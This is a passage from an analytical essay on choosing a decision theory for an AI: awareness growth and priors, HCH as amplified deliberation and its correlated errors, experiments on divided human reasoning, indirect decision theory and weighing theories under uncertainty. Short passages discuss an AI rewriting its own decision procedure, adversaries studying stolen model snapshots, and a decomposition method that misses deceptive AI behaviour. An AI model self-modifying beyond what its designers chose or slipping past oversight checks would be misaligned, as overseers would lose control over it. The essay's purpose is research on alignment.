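The answer now depends entirely on the revised prior, and Macé and colleagues leave the method of setting it to some other theory. Conditionalization is a well-supported rule for ordinary evidence. Suppose someone thinks their friend Jan is a liberal with probability 3/12, a centrist with 2/12 and a conservative with 7/12. If they learn that Jan isn't a conservative, the other two probabilities become 3/5 and 2/5, which keeps their ratio. But if they learn nothing about Jan and it just occurs to them that she might be a leftist, the rule doesn't give them new probabilities.

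In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* (2024), Pettigrew applies six arguments for conditionalization to cases where someone becomes aware of new possibilities. The arguments form three pairs, each with one about practical payoffs and one about the accuracy of beliefs. All six support conditionalization as the response to new evidence, but they support different rules for responding to new possibilities.

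| What the argument asks for | What it requires when awareness grows |
|---|---|
| The plan for changing beliefs that has the highest expected value by the prior | Nothing |
| A prior and a plan that no alternative is certain to beat | The prior must be an average of the beliefs one might come to have |
| The new beliefs that have the highest expected value by the prior | Keep the old probabilities if an old possibility splits; nothing if a new one is added |

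The first pair fails because nobody can calculate the value of such a plan. People can list the evidence they might receive but not the possibilities they might come to think of, since listing a possibility means already having thought of it. The requirement in the second row is very weak because a strange response to one new idea can be balanced by an equally strange response to another.

Only the third pair gives a substantial rule, and Pettigrew thinks it binds people only while they still treat their prior as authoritative. Someone who realizes that they would have started with different probabilities if they had been aware of more possibilities may stop treating the old ones that way. The effect is usually limited to related beliefs. Thinking of leftists for the first time may unsettle a person's beliefs about Jan's politics, but not about how many white rhinos are left. He thinks no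 norm governs when a prior should lose its authority.

If he is right, a closed-minded agent can't justify its policy just by citing its prior. Alice also has a positive reason to change her beliefs. If she stayed certain that the predictor was normal, she would pay $1 for a bet that returned $1 if it was normal and nothing if it wasn't. Once she is aware of the crazy type, she can see that this bet could lose her money and can't make her any. This is a reason to give the crazy type some probability, but it doesn't settle whether that probability should be above or below 0.1.

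A popular proposal called Reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities when someone thinks of a new one. Pettigrew rejects it, partly because of an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. A visitor to Bob's flat hears singing in the shower and thinks the singer is equally likely to be Bob, who is a tenant, or his landlord. "A tenant is singing" therefore also has a probability of one half. The visitor then realizes that there may be another tenant. If all the old ratios stay the same, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" must still be equally probable, which leaves no probability that the other tenant is singing.

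Steele and Stefánsson reach a similar conclusion because a new idea can change how likely the old ones seem relative to each other. For example, someone sees their partner slip into their best friend's house and suspects an affair. When another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party, an affair becomes less likely compared with ordinary friendship. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), an economics paper, mentions another difficulty: between opponents, one side may have introduced the new possibility strategically. Its model applies Reverse Bayesianism only to types of opponent that the newly informed party can't rule out.

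Even if Reverse Bayesianism were correct, it wouldn't help Alice, because it doesn't directly constrain the probability of the new possibility, which is the only number she needs.

### Leaving room for what hasn't occurred to anyone

Alice could try to prepare by admitting that she has probably missed something. Steele and Stefánsson think people can expect their awareness to grow without knowing what they will become aware of. They imagine someone deciding whether to go to the beach, who gives a probability of 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some other weather that they can't name. If this person expects to find the unnamed weather more likely once they have identified it, they should raise the 0.2 now. Steele and Stefánsson argue that, in general, a person's present probabilities should equal the average of those they expect to have when they are more aware, provided nothing else disturbs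 their thinking in the meantime.

They extend the principle to preferences. Paying now to avoid acting on greater awareness later means paying to act on less information, which they say could be irrational. This supports open-mindedness, but a normal predictor, unlike the weather, responds to people's plans. Against such a predictor, Alice gets 0 if she has bound herself to dare, and −1 if she may think of the crazy type and swerve.

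Macé and colleagues accept that even an agent following their preferred rule might sometimes want to become closed-minded. Keeping an open mind may take more computation, or the agent may fear acquiring beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse. Others may also respond differently to open-minded and closed-minded agents, for example because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment.

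*Unintended Consequences* (2026) includes a model of an agent who knows that her beliefs about causes may be incomplete but doesn't know what is missing. According to the paper, she could give the missing hypotheses a little probability if she knew what they were. If she doesn't, setting some probability aside doesn't determine what she should do. Suppose Alice reserves 5% for predictors she can't describe and is otherwise sure that the predictor is normal. If daring against the unknown predictors would cause an ordinary crash, a policy of daring is worth −0.5 and beats swerving. If it would cause a disaster worth −100, the policy is worth −5. She can choose only by guessing how bad the unimagined outcome is.

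People still disagree about the wider question of how to act under such ignorance. In August 2026, the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* gathered responses to Anthony DiGiovanni's series on how unawareness challenges people trying to do good impartially.

### Whether a reconstructed prior is evidence

An open-minded agent has to say what prior it should have had before it thought of the new possibility. Alice can't find this prior by remembering what she used to believe, because she had no opinion about crazy predictors. At most, there is a fact about what she would have believed if someone had mentioned them, which one could investigate by asking similar people who haven't yet seen a predictor dare. But an open-minded prior is defined by what she should have believed, according to her present standards.

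Some philosophers hold that any body of evidence permits only one set of probabilities. If they are right, there is a correct reconstruction for Alice to look for. Pettigrew points out that these philosophers don't need a special rule for awareness growth, because on their view the correct probabilities never depended on anyone's earlier beliefs. They do need a way to find those probabilities, and a simple method such as treating all possibilities alike gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided. Someone who treats "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative" as equally likely gives Jan a one in three chance of being a liberal. If they then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, and treat all four views as equally likely, the chance rises to one half.

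If the evidence permits more than one set of probabilities, as Pettigrew assumes for most of his argument, reconstruction is at least partly a new judgment. Two people with Alice's history could settle on probabilities of 0.05 and 0.5 without either making a mistake, and one would dare while the other would swerve.

Hindsight makes the judgment harder to trust. Alice thought of crazy predictors only because she saw one dare, and this may make them seem more common than they would have beforehand. If hindsight moves her figure from 0.05 to 0.5, she has updated on her observation while believing she was only filling a gap in her prior. She will also have little experience to correct it with. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) analyses a program that learns by trial and error and finds that its estimates become less accurate on average when it encounters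 something its model didn't include, because what it has learned now has to cover more situations.

Macé and colleagues suggest a more disciplined method, in which Alice asks what processes, such as evolution, might produce opponents who would rather crash than give way, and derives P(crazy) from how likely she already thought those processes were. Evidence from biology and history about how often stubbornness pays can help her, but she can't use it to decide which of that evidence belongs in the prior and which she should leave out as an updateless agent.

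Besides new kinds of opponent, she may discover better principles for setting priors. Macé and colleagues want open-minded agents to be able to revise their commitments in that case too, though they say it isn't clear that any such principles exist. An agent that does this may reverse a policy after changing its mind about method, even if it has learned nothing new about predictors.

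## What HCH could add to the evidence

Checking theorems, listing possible opponents and working out what a prior implies all take time, and HCH can supply a great deal of it. Suppose somebody puts the question "How updateless should this AI be?" to the person at the top of the tree. That person has one hour and may ask copies of themselves ten sub-questions. Each copy also has an hour and ten sub-questions, and the tree continues to six levels below the top, where people answer without help. The total is

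1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 hours,

or about 127 years of uninterrupted thought.

The person at the top might ask which predictors the AI is likely to meet, whether the theorems about self-modification are sound, and what a proposed rule would do in cases such as Bomb. They might also ask how much weight an unrealized branch deserves and which prior the AI should use. The copy who gets the theorems could give one step of a proof to each of ten others. The answers then come back up the tree as reports, and each person receives ten.

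People at the bottom do 90% of the work, and each of them sees only a fragment of the question. The person at the top sees the whole question but has little time. If they need ten minutes to divide the question and reach a verdict, that leaves five minutes for each of the ten reports.

Nobody knows how much such a tree could achieve. In the comments under *Humans consulting HCH*, a reader asked Christiano about a bigger tree with ten levels and a day for each person. Christiano guessed that, depending on the person, it might start without calculus and reach general relativity, at least if people could also pass each other pointers. He added that most people are less optimistic. The reader replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. This is a serious difficulty, because every new idea in the tree has to come with an explanation that a newcomer can learn and use within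 the day.

### What more hours can produce

Even a very capable tree would help more with some parts of the question than with others.

| Part of the question | What the copies can do | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Is a theorem about updateless agents correct? | Check every step of the proof | Nothing, if the proof is complete |
| Does a proposed rule have absurd results? | Invent cases and work out what the rule recommends | Cases that none of them would think of |
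| What kinds of opponent might the AI meet? | List far more kinds than one person would | Kinds that none of them would think of |
| How accurate are real predictors? | Put together what the person already knows | New measurements |
| How much weight should unrealized worlds get? | Work out what each weight commits an agent to | New data that favour one weight |
| Which prior should the AI use? | Work out which policies each prior favours | New data that favour one prior |

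More hours don't help with *L*, the weight on an unrealized branch, the way they help with a proof. A copy asked about *L* might ask others what an agent with *L* = 0.5 would do in ten different cases. They can calculate that correctly, but somebody then has to judge whether the results are acceptable. If that person passes the judgment down, the copy at the bottom gets a shorter question, such as "Should this agent hand over $100?", and relies on the same intuitions as the person at the top to answer it.

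In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe this problem in plans to have AI agents do safety research. Some research tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Splitting such a task leaves some parts with the same defect, for example when a judge must decide how relevant an experiment on one model is to the safety of another. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true of safety research, and nobody has shown that it is true of *L*.

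A commenter on Christiano's post goes further, objecting that a person who passes on only smaller questions will get the answer they would have reached alone, just sooner. That is about right for the data, since the copies begin with one person's memories. But the extra time matters, because nobody could do 127 years of checking alone. If *L* expresses what a person cares about, the checking matters for *L* too, because HCH could show them many more consequences of a given weight than they could find alone. They would see those consequences only in summary, and would have an hour to react.

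### Why numbers don't remove a shared error

It is tempting to think that a million judgments of *L* must be more reliable than one. Suppose *n* copies each give an estimate, each estimate has variance *s*², and any two have correlation *r*. The sum of the estimates has *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r* · *s*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

*s*² · (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

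As *n* grows, the second term approaches zero and the variance approaches *r* · *s*². Averaging therefore removes the errors that differ from copy to copy, but not the error they share.

Suppose there is a right value of *L* for this person, perhaps the one they would endorse after unlimited reflection. Suppose also that each copy typically misses it by 0.2, so *s*² is 0.04. The table gives the typical error of the average, which is the square root of its variance.

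| Number of copies | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.148 | 0.181 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.141 | 0.179 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.141 | 0.179 |

With *r* at 0.8, a million copies are hardly better than ten, but they would look far more reliable than they are. In a group of a thousand, each copy's estimate would typically differ from the group's average by only about 0.09. A statistician who treated the copies as independent would conclude that the average was accurate to about 0.003, when its typical error would be 0.179.

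People's repeated guesses about simple quantities show correlations of this size. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed almost 1.2 million entries in a Dutch casino chain's competitions to guess how many objects were in a large container. The correlation between a player's two guesses was above 0.8 when the player entered them at once, and about 0.5 when several weeks passed between them. The average of infinitely many guesses from one player would have been about as accurate as the average of guesses from two different players.

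Different people can share errors too. In a 2015 guessing game, more than 160,000 players estimated the number of casino chips in a container. The geometric mean of their guesses, the average best suited to such skewed data, was 41,278, nearly twice the actual number of 22,186.

Answers from HCH's copies may be even more alike than one player's successive guesses. A player who returns after three weeks has forgotten some things and noticed others, whereas the copies all start from the same moment in one person's life. Perfect copies given the same question and the same help will give the same answer, so *r* is 1 and asking again adds no information. The copies also share most of their starting intuitions about the mugger's offer, including any that depend on how somebody first explained it to them.

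Choosing a more expert person doesn't solve this. In Fiechter and Kornell's *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* (2021), participants estimated how many asterisks they had just seen. A dozen practice trials with feedback made them much more accurate, but averaging each person's repeated estimates no longer helped because they gave nearly the same answer each time. Averaging across people still helped. A decision theorist who has settled on refusing the mugger may be just as consistent, but without ever having had feedback on whether refusing is right.

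### Copies who argue with each other

A defender of HCH can reply that its members don't have to vote. The person at the top can tell one copy to make the best case for paying, another to make the best case for refusing, and a third to look for mistakes in both. Different instructions make copies think differently. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* describes an earlier experiment in which Herzog and Hertwig asked people for the dates of historical events, then told them to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and answer again. The average of the two answers tended to be closer to the truth than the first.

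Copies can also achieve more by arguing than by averaging their answers. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing a mistake in a proof, and that copies with different instructions notice it independently. The chance that at least one copy finds the mistake is about 63% with 1,000 copies and above 99.99% with 10,000. Only one copy needs to find it, because the others can see the mistake once that copy points it out.

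This is the best reason to expect something from HCH, and it covers a large part of the question. Many disputes about updatelessness contain calculation errors, hidden assumptions about the predictor or misdescribed cases, and copies could find these. But the method only works if people can recognize a good objection. They can do this for a step in a proof, but when a copy argues that the reward branch deserves no weight, the others have to judge the argument using the same intuitions that were in doubt. Adding more copies also can't produce an objection that nobody with this person's background would ever think of.

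The person at the top could also make a mistake when combining the reports. If all ten favour paying, and the person treats each as independent evidence that doubles the odds that paying is right, the odds are multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But the ten reports may be little stronger as evidence than one if they all rely on the same argument for a prior that gives the coin equal chances. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods for dividing up difficult judgments have no satisfactory way to combine correlated answers. The person could ask a copy to trace the reports' shared assumptions. That would expose the written assumptions, but perhaps not those that seemed too obvious to mention.

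### When the definition allows several answers

The tree above has a bottom, but the one in Christiano's original definition doesn't, so more than one set of answers may satisfy the definition. Each such set is called a fixed point. If the person repeats whatever the machine tells them about the mugger, "pay" and "refuse" are both fixed points.

A reader of *Humans consulting HCH* worried that the machine might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same answer. HCH might also be irrationally convinced of something while maintaining that nobody can communicate the proof. The reader asked whether a practical approximation would reach the right fixed point.

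Christiano accepted that HCH isn't uniquely defined if the questions aren't well-founded, that is, if some chains of questions never end with a person who answers unaided. He said that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method to find the good one by itself.

Fixing the depth at six levels removes the ambiguity, because the people at the bottom answer alone and their answers determine everything above them. It doesn't remove the danger that prompted the objection. One copy can still come up with a bad argument that this particular person finds irresistible, and each copy who reads it can be persuaded and pass it up to the top. This is more likely with a question about decision theory than with one about arithmetic, because the readers often have no way to check the argument other than whether it persuades them.

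### What kind of authority HCH has

How much such problems matter depends on what one takes HCH to be. *Epistemology of HCH* separates three roles that people often mix.

As a philosophical abstraction, HCH is a precise version of the vague idea of enlightened judgment. It can be assessed by how well it fits what people mean by that idea, for example that such a judgment should draw on many perspectives and shouldn't change without new information. There is no record of enlightened judgments to check it against. Someone who uses HCH in this role may say that its verdict on *L* is the person's considered view. That claim depends on the fit, which can fail in unexpected ways. Joe Collman has argued that a judge who wants the best for the world has a reason to reward valuable information that has nothing to do with the question. *Epistemology of HCH* applies this argument to HCH, where an altruistic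 person asked about the mugger might reply with unrelated information that is more useful.

As an intermediate alignment scheme, HCH is a target for people who build AI systems. They ask how closely a real program can approximate it and what resources that would take, and they assume its answers are worth having. Coherent extrapolated volition, another account of what a person truly wants, defines this as what the person would want if they had all the facts, enough time and a good understanding of themselves, but it doesn't specify a procedure for finding this out. HCH gives its members time to think but no facts that the person lacked, so the two also differ in the evidence they provide.

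HCH can also serve as a model of computation. A theorist replaces the human with a black box that has specified abilities and asks which problems the tree can solve. Demski has compared this model with logical induction, a method for reasoning under logical uncertainty. He sees no reason to expect HCH to have the same rationality guarantees by default, although suitable assumptions about the human might supply some of them. For instance, if the human's beliefs allow a series of bets that is certain to lose money, somebody in the tree would have to notice and correct them.

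A result about one role doesn't carry over to the others. A proof that the tree can solve a huge class of mathematical problems would give no evidence about whether its verdict on *L* deserves respect, because each of those problems, unlike the judgment of *L*, has a right answer fixed by its definition.

### Dai on philosophy as a capacity nobody understands

Humans have made progress on confusing questions before, often without knowing how they did it, which gives some hope for the parts without data. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. He thinks it may be a fully general way of solving problems, but a painfully slow one. Philosophical disputes may go on through any number of arguments and replies, without the kind of proof that can settle a mathematical dispute.

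Dai compares this to a machine that can revise its output. The machine solves a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is right, but an observer never knows whether another revision is coming. An HCH tree with six levels stops at a fixed point in the debate. One could run HCH with four levels (11,111 hours), five (111,111 hours) and six (1,111,111 hours) to see whether the verdict changes. A stable verdict would be mildly reassuring, although the same error could affect all three runs.

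Dai also divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. People propose ideas, evaluate them, and are changed inwardly by doing both, which affects how they propose and evaluate later. He says a machine would find it hard to learn philosophy from examples because nobody can observe this inner change. The change is also a problem for HCH. A philosopher who works on updatelessness for ten years becomes a different thinker, but every member of HCH begins as the same person and has only an hour. A copy can pass on to the others only what fits in a written answer.

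Dai describes a "black-box metaphilosophical AI" that would build on human ability by using the minds of human philosophers to solve philosophical problems, without its builders understanding what those philosophers are doing. The white-box alternative is to understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm. HCH is close to the black-box approach because its definition specifies who consults whom but not how the human thinks.

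This approach makes sense only if humans start with good enough philosophical ability. Dai guesses that sound philosophical method has a larger basin of attraction than sound decision theory, meaning that people can start further from it and still correct their way to it. His evidence is that humans clearly don't already use a decision theory that would correct itself into the right one, but plausibly do philosophy in a way that would correct itself into a sound method. The first claim is plausible, since updateless agents with very different priors can each approve of their own rule. The second is much less certain. People do give up arguments when they see a flaw, but philosophers have disagreed about some questions for centuries.

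A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) doubts that there is a correct method for people to be attracted to, and suggests that they may just be improvising from their background and environment. Dai calls this "definitely a possibility" and wishes more people would study it. The commenter also says humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. HCH is an extreme case of such reasoning. Its members could test a claim about real predictors if they were given access to one, but they could not learn *L* from any contact with reality.

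In the discussion under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, a reader suggests HCH as a good candidate for a reasoning process to protect and run for a long time, though it may have bugs. Dai prefers to imagine a group of the best philosophers and AI researchers in a safe place, free to delegate to other processes but under no pressure to do so. His group would avoid the one-hour limit and include people with different intuitions. If judgments about *L* are at all like guesses in the casino competitions, adding a second person could help more than adding a million copies of the first.

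### What experiments on divided reasoning have tested

Researchers have tried small versions of this division of work with real people. In an early experiment, the research organisation Ought (2020) had an expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge then saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold.

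The analysis covered 2,722 judgments of 49 arguments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the larger arguments and the most favourable scoring rule, the combined judgments accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose that rule after seeing the data, and other rules did considerably worse, partly because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

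Some of the mistakes arose because the evidence was clear only when the pieces were read together. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. A judge who saw only short quotations with the words "kids" and "brats" could easily believe it. The rest of the review made clear that the activists were adults, but no short quotation did. A judge could wrongly accept an argument about updatelessness for the same reason, if each step looked reasonable but the steps relied on different priors.

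The later *Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) studies where people struggle by setting separate tasks for splitting a factual question into simpler ones, answering those from supplied paragraphs, and combining the answers without seeing the paragraphs again. The separation is useful because HCH needs the same person to be good at all three.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had the language model GPT-5-mini split difficult questions into an average of about nine parts. Human participants answered the parts where the model's confidence was low, and the model combined all the answers into a final one.

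| Type of question | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | +25 |
| Very hard questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 |
| Facts that people can look up (FACTS Search) | +10 |
| Detecting deception (three sets) | 0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −41.7 |

The final test had only 122 questions, so the figures for single sets are rough. The participants also weren't specialists, and a model split the questions and combined the answers, which people would do in HCH. But the failure on deception could still happen in HCH. When asked whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced sub-questions about gardening, so nobody answering them was asked about the AI's behavior. The person at the top of HCH could likewise send out ten good questions about theorems and predictors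 and never ask how much weight the other branch deserves.

Xu and colleagues also showed participants the model's two most likely answers with explanations. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller rise could easily be due to chance. People accepted good suggestions much more reliably than they overruled bad ones. A person in HCH reads suggestions from someone who thinks exactly as they do, which probably makes bad ones even harder to reject.

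All of these experiments used questions with checkable answers. Ought came closest to an exception, because its claims concerned the interpretation of a text, but it took the experts' verdict as the truth. Doubt about whether the claim was true still contributed to five of the 12 cases in which one version of the scoring wrongly rejected it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing such methods on problems that experts can judge but novices can't, or on finished research that a model hasn't seen. Success on those tests would show that divided reasoning can handle difficult judgment, but applying the result to *L* would still be an extrapolation.

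Researchers could run another test without knowing the right answer. They could build one small tree from people who initially want to pay the mugger and another from people who want to refuse, then see whether the trees' verdicts move closer together. If each tree returned its members' initial view, that would be good evidence that the method mostly magnifies the views people start with. If both trees reached the same verdict, deliberation might have corrected people's initial mistakes, or both groups might share an assumption that neither had thought to question.

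## Choosing for an AI while the question is open

Designers may have to release an AI long before anybody has run such tests, and before any other form of deliberation has reached a verdict. Paul Christiano suggests that the AI could act on its best guess about that verdict. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, he starts from a function that gives a value to each possible world *w*:

U(*w*) = how good he would judge *w* to be after an idealized process of reflection.

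To use U, the AI has to find the act *a* with the highest expected U given do(*a*). Somebody must first say what the "do" means, which is where causal and evidential theory disagree. Somebody must also choose a probability distribution over worlds. Christiano would like to leave both tasks to the AI, so he replaces U with a function that values acts directly:

U′(*a*) = how good he would judge *a* to be after an idealized process of reflection.

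The AI then takes the act with the highest expected U′. Nobody has to define expected utility in advance, because the people reflecting would work out a definition while judging the act. Until then, the AI weights each judgment they might reach by its probability. Suppose it thinks there is a 15% chance that they would value paying the mugger at $450 and an 85% chance that they would value it at −$100. The expected U′ of paying is 0.15 × $450 − 0.85 × $100 = −$17.50, so the AI keeps its money.

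Christiano admits that this feels like a cheat but thinks it isn't one. The AI still has to reason about what will happen if it acts, and the proposal only spares its designers from committing to one philosophical account of that reasoning. He also thinks U′ may be easier to define than U, because acts are "close to home", while worlds are so complex that people might have to think for ages to judge them and become very different people in the process. Judging an act requires some knowledge of its consequences, but he says the reflection only needs to be as wise as the AI. If the AI can't anticipate that people would like an act, their liking it won't affect what the AI does.

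Christiano's remaining doubt is about the internal structure of AI systems. A very capable system probably won't calculate a value for every possible act and take the best one, since it will also have to decide what to think about. Maximizing expected U might be a useful principle for organizing such a system, and he isn't sure that maximizing expected U′ could replace it. He calls this uncertainty the best reason to study decision theory today, but he thinks people may still be able to leave the subject to an AI.

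### What the reflection is asked

Counterfactual mugging exposes another gap, because U′ doesn't specify what the people reflecting know about the coin.

| Question put to the reflection | Verdict of updateful people | Verdict of updateless people |
|---|---|---|
| The coin has landed on the asked branch. Should the AI pay? | Refuse | Pay |
| Nobody has tossed the coin yet. What should the AI do if asked? | Pay | Pay |
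| The AI must pay if the 10,000th digit of pi is even. What should it do if asked? | Refuse, once they have computed the digit | Pay |

The wording of the question about the coin matters only if the reflection turns out updateful, in which case whoever words the question also determines the answer. The question in U′ is about acts, and the AI can only hand over the $100 after it has heard the request, so the natural wording favours refusal. In the third row, the designer can't avoid this by leaving out the fact, because a million hours of reflection is enough to work out the digit.

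Christiano could reply that people who reflect well would notice how much depends on the wording and consider both versions. This would help if they had overlooked something. But an updateful person who considered both could consistently say that the AI should have bound itself to pay and that, since it didn't, it should now refuse. The designer would still need to decide which of these statements the AI should act on.

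The predictor still matters if an AI defers to reflection, because foreseeing what the AI would do requires foreseeing what it would expect the reflection to approve. If it would expect the reflection to approve refusing, the AI gets nothing in the reward branch.

A designer who wants the AI to pay could hide all of the AI's observations from the reflection, but that would also hide any police report that the predictor is a swindler. Asking the reflection for a policy is better, because a policy can be to pay honest predictors and refuse dishonest ones. But a complete policy must also cover histories the AI never had. After 30 yes-or-no observations, there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible histories, and the policy needs a response to each. The designer could instead ask for a policy that covers only the coin and a few other facts, but choosing those facts means choosing how updateless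 the AI will be, which the reflection was supposed to decide.

A language model's verdict on decision theories can depend on context. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had reported that Anthropic's model Claude treated functional decision theory as obviously correct. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, he adds that when other people asked in different contexts, Claude told them it wasn't obvious which theory was right. He thinks his own question wasn't neutral enough, partly because Claude had access to his identity and to memories of earlier conversations. These few chats are only informal evidence, but an AI that guesses at U′ would have to make a similar judgment, and its designers would want to know whether its guess depended on who was asking.

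### What happens if the designers wait

Suppose the designers release an updateful AI and give themselves a year to decide. The AI expects a new mugger's coin every week. Before each toss, being an agent that pays is worth $450, which comes to $23,400 over 52 weeks. If the AI can rewrite itself, it has a reason to become updateless about those coins on its first day. It would then judge them from whatever it believed that day, a starting point that nobody chose. If the designers prevent this while they decide, they give up the $23,400.

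The default starting point also leaves the AI exposed to people who studied it earlier. Soares and Fallenstein show this with Retro Blackmail, a variant of their blackmail story. The blackmailer obtains the AI's original source code, and the AI then gets a chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. A causal AI doesn't rewrite itself to refuse, because the blackmailer bases his prediction on the old code, which the AI can no longer change. It calculates that committing to refuse would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that causal agents that modify themselves won't arrive at a satisfactory way of deciding, and they say evidential agents have similar trouble.

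*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* argues that people lose almost nothing by committing late, because nobody has been predicting their earlier selves in enough detail to distinguish a person who makes a commitment from one who was updateless all along. An AI is in a worse position, because earlier versions of it may still exist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions that the company takes snapshots of a model at various points in training. Somebody who stole a snapshot could study the model as it was before it adopted any commitment.

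Designers who commit the AI at once avoid these losses, but they may give it a poor prior, such as one that takes Lizard World seriously. They also can't count on the AI to object, since an updateless agent can approve of its own policy even when its prior is bad. *Functional Decision Theory* describes an agent, Fiona, who receives a blackmail letter because the blackmailer wrongly predicted that she would pay. She refuses, although she knows he made a mistake and that refusing will leave her worse off than paying. An AI with a bad prior could stick to its policy just as firmly.

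Which mistake is worse depends largely on how often the AI will deal with predictors. If it meets one mugger a year, the designers give up only $450 by blocking self-modification for that year, so waiting is more sensible. If other agents inspect its code every day, the losses from waiting grow quickly.

### Giving each theory some weight

Designers who can't wait could treat uncertainty about decision theory like other uncertainty. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, proposes ranking acts by

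MEV(*A*) = Σ Pr(*Dᵢ*) · V*ᵢ*(*A*),

where the sum runs over decision theories, Pr(*Dᵢ*) is the agent's confidence that theory *Dᵢ* is correct, and V*ᵢ*(*A*) is the value that theory gives to the act. MEV stands for meta expected value.

MacAskill motivates the rule with two versions of Newcomb's problem. In the first, the visible box holds a stick of gum, and the closed box holds a wish that would save a million children if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box. Taking both boxes seems foolish, because even according to causal theory the agent gains only the gum by doing so. In the second, the visible box holds a wish of the same kind, and the closed box may hold another wish and the gum. Here, leaving the visible box behind seems foolish. Evidential theory recommends taking one box in both cases and causal theory recommends taking two, so neither can explain why the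 intuition changes. He suggests that people give both theories some weight and follow the one according to which more is at stake.

*The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, adds an argument about paying for information. Suppose someone facing Newcomb's problem, with lives at stake, can pay $5 for a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. Each theory implies that buying the book is a waste, since the theory already recommends an act. Yet refusing to spend $5 would seem reckless, so there must be some sense of "ought" that takes into account uncertainty about which theory is correct.

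For the mugger's offer, let *k* be the designers' confidence in the updateless theory. If it is right, paying is worth $450, and if the updateful theory is right, paying loses $100. The AI should then pay if

*k* × $450 > (1 − *k*) × $100,

which means that *k* must exceed 100/550, or about 0.18.

But the $450 is an average taken before the toss, with each branch given half weight, while the $100 is the loss in the branch where the agent is asked to pay, counted in full. Counting both branches in full under the updateless theory makes the gain from paying $1,000 − $100 = $900. The condition becomes *k* × $900 > (1 − *k*) × $100, so *k* only has to exceed 0.1, which is also the threshold for *L*, the weight on the unrealized branch. On this scale, an agent that gives the updateless theory probability *k* acts like one that is certain that *L* = *k*.

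| Scale | Gain if the updateless theory is right | Loss if the updateful theory is right | Pay if *k* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before the toss against loss after it | $450 | $100 | 0.18 |
| Asked branch counted in full by both theories | $900 | $100 | 0.10 |
| Each theory's stake treated as equally important | 1 unit | 1 unit | 0.50 |

The AI that gave paying a 15% chance of approval would refuse on the first scale and pay on the second, where the expected gain is 0.15 × $900 − 0.85 × $100 = $50. The value of reflection also changes. A book that settled the matter would be worth $67.50 to this AI on the first scale, because the AI would pay if the book supported paying. On the second scale, where the AI would pay without the book, the book would be worth $85 because it would help the AI avoid losses.

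### Looking for a common scale

MacAskill and colleagues think different decision theories can share a scale because they should share a value function. People use a decision theory only to decide how to act on the values they already have. In a footnote to his thesis, MacAskill suggests matching the scales of evidential and causal decision theory in the many cases where the two agree. Updateful and updateless theories agree about choices that affect only the agent's own branch. If losing $100 in such a case should count the same under both, the second scale is the right one.

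That scale has a clear advantage over the first, because irrelevant events don't change its threshold. Suppose the AI recorded 20 irrelevant coin tosses before the mugger appeared, and the predictor forecasts what the AI would do after exactly those results. Judged from before all the tosses, paying after that sequence is worth $450 divided by 1,048,576, or about $0.0004. The offer is the same, but *k* would now have to exceed 0.99999 on the first scale, while the threshold on the second is still 0.1.

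The second scale does much worse in Bomb. If the branch with the bomb counts in full, the $100 that an agent saves in each of the other branches by taking the left box adds up to $10²⁶. An agent that values its life at $10 million should then burn to death if it gives the updateless theory more than a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of being right, or one in ten billion billion. The first scale gives a more sensible answer, since it would require *k* to exceed 0.99999. So neither scale is acceptable in every case, and designers who picked one for each case would be choosing the verdict themselves.

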